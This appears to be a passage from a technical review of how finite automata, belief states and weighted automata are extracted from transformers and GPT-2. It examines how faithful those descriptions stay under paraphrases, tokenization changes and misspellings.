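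Carrasco and colleagues repeated the question about men, women and subjects with two tokenizer settings, keeping only GPT-2's two most likely choices. One setting puts a space before each word, which makes " medicine" a single token. The other omits the space, so the tokenizer splits "medicine" into "med", "ic" and "ine", and the program multiplies their probabilities.

| Opening | With the space | Without the space |
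|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 57%, engineering 43% | art 72%, math 28% |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 65%, business 35% | art 80%, engineering 20% |

For each opening, the two settings have no subject in common, so an automaton learned with one would never predict a subject that GPT-2 produces with the other. The bias would also look different, because engineering appears only for men with one setting and only for women with the other.

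This differs from ReLM's test of tokenization, where the text stays the same. Removing the spaces runs the words together, so the second setting is closer to a typing error. That setting may favour short words such as "art" because a word split into several tokens needs a high probability at every step. Carrasco and colleagues did not reword the sentence in any other way.

One experiment measured how well a learned automaton matches GPT-2 at generating numbers. Each produced 10,000 decimals between 0 and 1, one digit at a time, and three statistical tests found no significant difference between the two sets (p-values of 0.49 to 0.86). When GPT-2 could also use tokens with several digits, a coarse test again found no significant difference, but finer tests found a clear one. These results compare overall distributions for one fixed task, so they don't show whether the automaton would still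 match GPT-2 if the prompt changed.

Researchers have not settled how much two sets of probabilities may differ and still count as the same. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) concludes that learning with such tolerances is not yet well understood. A loose tolerance can hide the effect of a synonym, as with the automata of Weiss and colleagues, but a strict one can separate two wordings over a trivial difference in probability.

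## Finite-state descriptions of transformers

The automata learned from constrained GPT-2 describe only its outputs. To describe what happens inside a transformer, researchers must first decide what counts as its state, because a transformer doesn't carry a single vector from word to word. Most have worked with artificial symbols whose hidden rules they knew. Those experiments can't measure fidelity on paraphrases, but they show how a finite-state description can look accurate overall and still be wrong about the network.

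### Automata from transformers trained on formal languages

In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang and colleagues used a second network to make up for the transformer's lack of a state. They trained BERT, a transformer that reads a whole string at once, to recognise 16 regular languages (regular languages are those that a DFA can recognise exactly). They then trained an RNN to copy both the transformer's answers and the vector from which it computes each answer, and applied the L* method of Weiss and colleagues to the RNN.

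For the eight languages that the transformer learned perfectly, the DFA always gave the same answer as the transformer. For three that it learned imperfectly, agreement was 95% to 99%. On the other five languages, the transformer did little better than guessing. Agreement was 69% to 76% for four of these. Some of the DFAs had around 30 states, although fewer than ten are typically enough for the languages. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the transformer had memorised common patterns instead of learning the rule.

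The fifth was Parity, the language of strings with an odd number of ones. The transformer was right on 50.1% of strings, and the RNN agreed with the transformer on 49.9%. Yet the DFA extracted from the RNN agreed with the transformer on 99.6%. If these figures come from the same strings, the DFA agreed with the RNN on at most 49.9% + 0.4% = 50.3% of them, so it didn't describe the RNN. The transformer may have given nearly every string the same answer, in which case a DFA with a single state would be enough for near-perfect fidelity.

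Adriaensen and Maene (2024) object in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* that a DFA obtained this way reflects the RNN, not the transformer. They apply L* directly to the transformer, using the vector just before its output layer as the state. This produces a Moore machine, which is a DFA whose states can carry any label instead of only "accept" or "reject".

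They trained small transformers on strings of 32 symbols from seven languages and tested them on strings of 100. For five languages, they recovered the correct machine in all three runs. For Parity, they recovered it in two of three runs, although the transformers had not learned the language. The Parity transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and over the last ten positions of the long strings they agreed with the extracted machines only 50% of the time. Anyone reading the correct diagram would have wrongly concluded that the transformer follows the rule on strings of any length. Rewording a string differs from lengthening it, but it can also take a network beyond the inputs on which it was compared with its automaton.

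Adriaensen and Maene also trained transformers only on strings that belong to the target language, which resembles how language models learn from existing text. One of the languages contains only strings of ones. The correct machine for it has a "garbage state", which it enters at the first zero and never leaves. The training strings for this language contained no zeros, and the extracted machines had no garbage state. Over the last ten positions of the test strings, the transformers were always wrong and the extracted machines always matched their outputs. The machines accurately described transformers that had learned the wrong language, which a diagram of the intended language would not have done.

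*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) reports that attempts to infer automata from transformers have had mixed success, and that it is unclear whether transformers can learn regular languages robustly. Lin and Barcelo (2025) explain in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* that parity is especially hard because changing any one symbol changes the correct answer. Transformers tend to learn functions whose output rarely depends on a single symbol. This tendency might lead them to ignore a typo but also to miss an added "not".

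*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) models the actions of language-model agents rather than their language. Its automata record which action follows which in the agents' logs, and they help predict the next step and failures. As with *ProbGuard*, rewording an instruction affects such an automaton only if the agent then acts differently.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

The best way to track an HMM's hidden state from its text is to keep a probability for each state and update these probabilities after every symbol. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) call this list a belief state and look for it inside transformers.

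Let η be the current list, written as a row. Let T(x) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the HMM, when in state i, emits the symbol x and moves to state j. After the reader sees x, the new list is

η′ = η · T(x) / (sum of the entries of η · T(x)).

Apart from the division, which makes the probabilities sum to 1, this is how a WFA processes a symbol.

One of their processes emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. A reader who starts at an unknown point gives each position in the cycle a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is 0, it was either the fixed 0, with weight 1/3, or the random bit, with weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives a probability of 2/3 that the fixed 1 comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If the second symbol is also 0, it must have been the fixed 0, so the reader knows that a 1 follows.

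Another process has only three hidden states and three symbols, but its belief states form a fractal with infinitely many points. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this process and fitted a linear function from the 64 numbers in its last layer to the correct beliefs. The function's outputs closely reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern disappeared. Since a DFA has finitely many states, any DFA for such a network must merge beliefs that the network represents separately.

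Merging states by prediction, as the news automaton of Wei and colleagues does, can lose information that matters later. Shai and colleagues tested this on a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the transformer's vectors closely followed the distances between beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but followed the distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (0.31). So two wordings of a sentence's opening may not be fully interchangeable even if a model predicts the same next word after both.

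These processes have three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues expect that a belief state for natural language would have too many dimensions for a model's vectors, so the model could keep only a compressed version. They did not test whether the transformer uses the beliefs to make its predictions.

### Does the network use the states, and did it learn them?

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) examined both questions with an HMM that has four hidden states and six visible symbols. The HMM's transition probabilities stay fixed, but the paper varies how clearly the symbols identify the state. In the clear version, three of the states emit their most common symbol 72% to 78% of the time. In the middle version, the range is 35% to 65%. In the hard version, it is 22% to 25%, not far above the 17% expected if all six symbols were equally likely.

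He trained five small transformers on each version, and all 15 predicted the next symbol almost as well as an ideal observer who knows the HMM. He then sorted their internal vectors into four clusters with k-means, matched the clusters to the hidden states using labelled sequences, and counted the moves between clusters in new sequences. If T[i, j] is the true probability of moving from state i to state j, and R[i, j] is the probability recovered from the counts, the error for state i is

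Σⱼ T[i, j] · ln(T[i, j] / R[i, j]).

The table gives the average over the four states, so 0 would be a perfect recovery. For comparison, X repeated the procedure with untrained transformers, whose weights still had their random starting values. He also shuffled the order of the recovered states:

| How clearly symbols identify the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
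| Partly | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hardly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the clear version, untrained transformers gave almost the same result as the trained network, and the small difference could easily be chance. So although the trained network's error is less than a third of the shuffled one, this doesn't show that training taught it the four states. Even an untrained transformer passes on some information about the symbols it reads. If a symbol nearly gives away the hidden state, sorting vectors by the symbols behind them probably recovers much of the HMM, and the Markov chain then describes the data rather than what the network learned.

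Training clearly helped only in the middle version, where it reduced the error in all five runs. In the hard version, the trained networks did no better than randomly chosen states, which gave an error of 0.359.

An untrained control would be useful for natural text too. The Markov chains in *LUNA* might separate Shakespearean sentences from ordinary ones even if the vectors came from an untrained Llama, just because the words differ.

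To find out whether the trained networks use the recovered states, X replaced the vector at one position with a vector from another sequence. If the states matter, a replacement from a different state should change the network's prediction more than one from the same state. The table shows how far the output probabilities moved, measured by the same kind of divergence as above:

| How clearly symbols identify the state | Replacement from the same state | Replacement from a different state | Difference |
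|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.00873 | 0.23562 | 0.2269 |
| Partly | 0.00731 | 0.07950 | 0.0722 |
| Hardly | 0.00099 | 0.00302 | 0.00203 |

In the clear version, a replacement vector from a different state had 27 times the effect of one from the same state. So the trained networks use this distinction, even though the vectors of an untrained network already contain it. In the hard version, the effect was consistent but tiny. When X inserted a state's average vector here, the output came about as close to the target with a wrong state as with the right one.

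The networks predicted almost perfectly in the hard version, so the failure lies in the four-cluster description. When every symbol is weak evidence, an ideal observer rarely becomes sure of any state, and its beliefs shift gradually instead of jumping between four clear alternatives, so four clusters summarize even an accurate network poorly.

The ambiguous symbols are only an analogy for typos and slang. X trained new transformers for each version and built a new chain for each transformer, so no network received symbols more ambiguous than those in its training. A paraphrase, however, is given to an already trained network, and it may be perfectly clear. "The film isn't good" is no more ambiguous than "the film is not good". X writes that the evidence does not support claims about typos or slang in natural-language models.

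A test closer to rewording would keep a sequence of hidden states fixed and draw new symbols for it. The researcher could then check whether the chain built from the original sequences still describes the network on the new ones. The comparison would have to allow for some real changes, because the new symbols are new evidence and would change even an ideal observer's beliefs.

### A hidden state planted in English

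In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) moved this kind of experiment closer to real language. The language model Gemma wrote 400,000 short texts while a program pushed its internal vectors in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the program switched to one of the two neighbouring directions. The texts look ordinary, but the active direction slightly alters which words Gemma chooses. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on the texts and tried to read the active direction from the new model's vectors.

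A linear function of these vectors explained 49% of the variation in the beliefs of an ideal observer that knows how Gemma responds to each direction. The function identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. But most of the explained variation doesn't depend on having learned the ring. A control transformer, trained on texts in which the program could jump to any of the other seven directions, explained 41% of the variation on the same test texts.

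A hidden state like this could easily disappear in a paraphrase, because it exists only as a slight preference for some words over others. Replacing words with synonyms would keep the text's meaning but could erase the evidence of the active direction. A transformer that tracks the direction correctly should then end up in a different internal state, and an automaton that follows the transformer should change state too.

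Models trained on real text may also process hidden states in more than one way. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open language models sequences from 75 different HMMs, without training them further. The models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer as the sequences grew longer, but no single algorithm matched the predictions for every HMM and every length. An automaton that describes a model well on one kind of sequence may therefore fail on another. Dai and colleagues also found that early layers contain information that later layers bypass, so reading a state from a vector does not show that the model uses it there.

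They also trained a very small transformer on one HMM with three symbols. Its attention fell mostly on recent symbols, and its output weights closely matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight. A machine that remembers the last eight symbols exactly is a finite automaton, but it has 3⁸ = 6,561 states, and changing any of the eight symbols puts it in a different state. If the symbols were words, replacing one of them with a synonym would also change the state.

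### Rewriting attention as a running average

Some simplified transformers can be converted exactly into finite automata. Lin and Barcelo describe a kind that attends at each step to only the earlier position with the highest score, and whose only information about position is which tokens came earlier. For any such transformer, a program can construct a finite automaton that accepts exactly the same strings, so the two still agree when the wording changes. But practical transformers use soft attention, which averages over all positions, and researchers have not yet worked out exactly which languages they can recognise.

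Agarwal and colleagues start from soft attention in a one-layer transformer. Each token i has a "key" vector kᵢ and a "value" vector vᵢ, and the last token has a "query" vector q. Attention computes a weighted average of the values:

h = Σᵢ wᵢ · vᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = e^(q · kᵢ).

They show how a recurrent network could compute this average one token at a time. It keeps the total weight W so far and the average f so far. When a token with weight w and value v arrives, the new average is

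(w / (W + w)) · v + (W / (W + w)) · f,

and the new total is W + w. (Agarwal and colleagues store the logarithm of the total, which gives the same result.) Here is an example with single numbers as values:

| Token | Weight | Value | Total weight | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 10 = 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 5 |

Calculating the average directly also gives (10 + 6 + 24) / 8 = 5. But the published proof treats f as the weighted sum, which would be 40, and divides it by the total weight at the end. Since the update already produces the average, this extra division turns the correct answer of 5 into 0.625. Removing the division fixes the error.

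The query causes a more serious problem because all the weights depend on the last token's query. The recurrent network would therefore need the last token before it read the first. If another token follows, its query changes all the earlier weights. In this one-layer model, a query depends only on its own token, so the network could keep a separate total and average for every token that might come last. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would need 50,000 of each. This fix fails for deeper transformers, where the queries in later layers also depend on the preceding text.

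The model in the proof also has no information about word order beyond which token is last. If each word is one token, the model must give the same score to "the dog chased the cat yesterday" and "the cat chased the dog yesterday".

### A table of every opening and continuation

The next step, turning the recurrent network into a WFA, uses only the network's scores. Those scores could come straight from the transformer, so the problems with the recurrent form don't affect this step.

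Agarwal and colleagues arrange the scores in a Hankel matrix. Like the observation table of L*, it has a row for each opening and a column for each continuation, but its entries are scores instead of yes-or-no answers. Suppose that a text's score starts at 1 and halves with every "not":

| Opening | followed by nothing | followed by "not" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0.5 |
| not | 0.5 | 0.25 |

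The second row is half the first, so every row is a multiple of a single row and the matrix has rank 1. By a classical theorem, the rank of the full matrix equals the number of states in the smallest WFA that produces the scores. Here, one state is enough, with a weight of 0.5 on "not".

A transformer's scores are unlikely to fit a WFA exactly, so the method uses singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into simple patterns ordered by size. It keeps the r largest patterns and derives a WFA with r states from them. For any string up to a chosen length, the error is at most the size of the largest discarded pattern multiplied by a factor that depends on the vocabulary, the length and r. Agarwal and colleagues do not give the factor's value, and a large vocabulary could make it too large for this guarantee to be useful.

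The size of the table rules the method out anyway, as it did for the news titles. With 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token strings. A table with a row and a column for each has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries, and the method needs another table of that size for every token in the vocabulary. The decomposition would take more than 10²⁸ steps. Even then, the guarantee would cover only texts of at most two tokens, so it would not cover "the film isn't good".

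Agarwal and colleagues suggest sampling to reduce the computation. But if the program sampled from ordinary text, the entries most likely to be missing would be rare words and misspellings, as in the news automaton.

### Close overall, wrong on every misspelling

Agarwal and colleagues also propose an identity test, which checks whether a known automaton matches a language model that the tester can only sample from. The test treats both as sources of random text. If the model produces a text x with probability P(x) and the automaton produces it with probability Q(x), the distance between them is

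Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all texts x.

This is 0 if the two sources are identical and 2 if they have no texts in common.

The program first finds a length that the automaton's texts rarely exceed. It then draws texts from the language model and rejects the automaton if too many are longer. Otherwise, it compares the frequency of each shorter text with the probability the automaton assigns it. For k possible texts and a tolerance of ε, the number of samples needed grows roughly as √k / ε² + k / ln k. With 50,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the test needs about 120 million samples for texts of up to two tokens and about 4 trillion for up to three.

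The proof also doesn't support its conclusion that the test very probably accepts every automaton at a distance below ε and rejects every one above it. It assumes that if the total distance is below ε, the part due to short texts is below ε/3. That doesn't follow, since short texts could account for all of a distance of 0.9ε. A realistic version of the test could accept automata that are clearly close and reject those that are clearly far away, but with no guarantee for those in between.

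Even a perfect test of this distance could miss rare wordings, as the 1% guarantee for edited strings does. Suppose misspelled texts make up 1% of a language model's output, and the automaton never produces them but spreads their 1% over correctly spelled texts. The missing texts add 0.01 to the distance, and the extra probability on the other texts adds another 0.01. The total is 0.02, so the automaton would pass with a tolerance of 0.1.

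The same arithmetic applies to any kind of variation. If a group of texts has total probability p, an automaton can be completely wrong about them and add only 2p to the distance. A stricter tolerance would catch the failure on misspellings but could still miss a failure on a rarer dialect.

Some measures of closeness penalise impossible texts more heavily. Suresh, Roark and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata*, fit automata to language models for uses such as phone keyboards, which need fast predictions. They minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

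Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

This is infinite if the automaton gives zero probability to any text the model can produce, so the automaton in the example would fail immediately. Suresh and colleagues cover word combinations missing from the data by letting their automata fall back on a shorter history when no transition matches.

But the divergence still weights each text by how often the model produces it. Suppose misspelled texts make up 1% of the model's output, and the automaton gives each one a hundredth of the probability the model gives it and spreads the rest proportionally over the other texts. The divergence is then 0.01 × ln 100 + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.9999), or about 0.036. An automaton fitted this way could therefore have a low divergence and still underestimate the probability of every misspelled text by a factor of 100.
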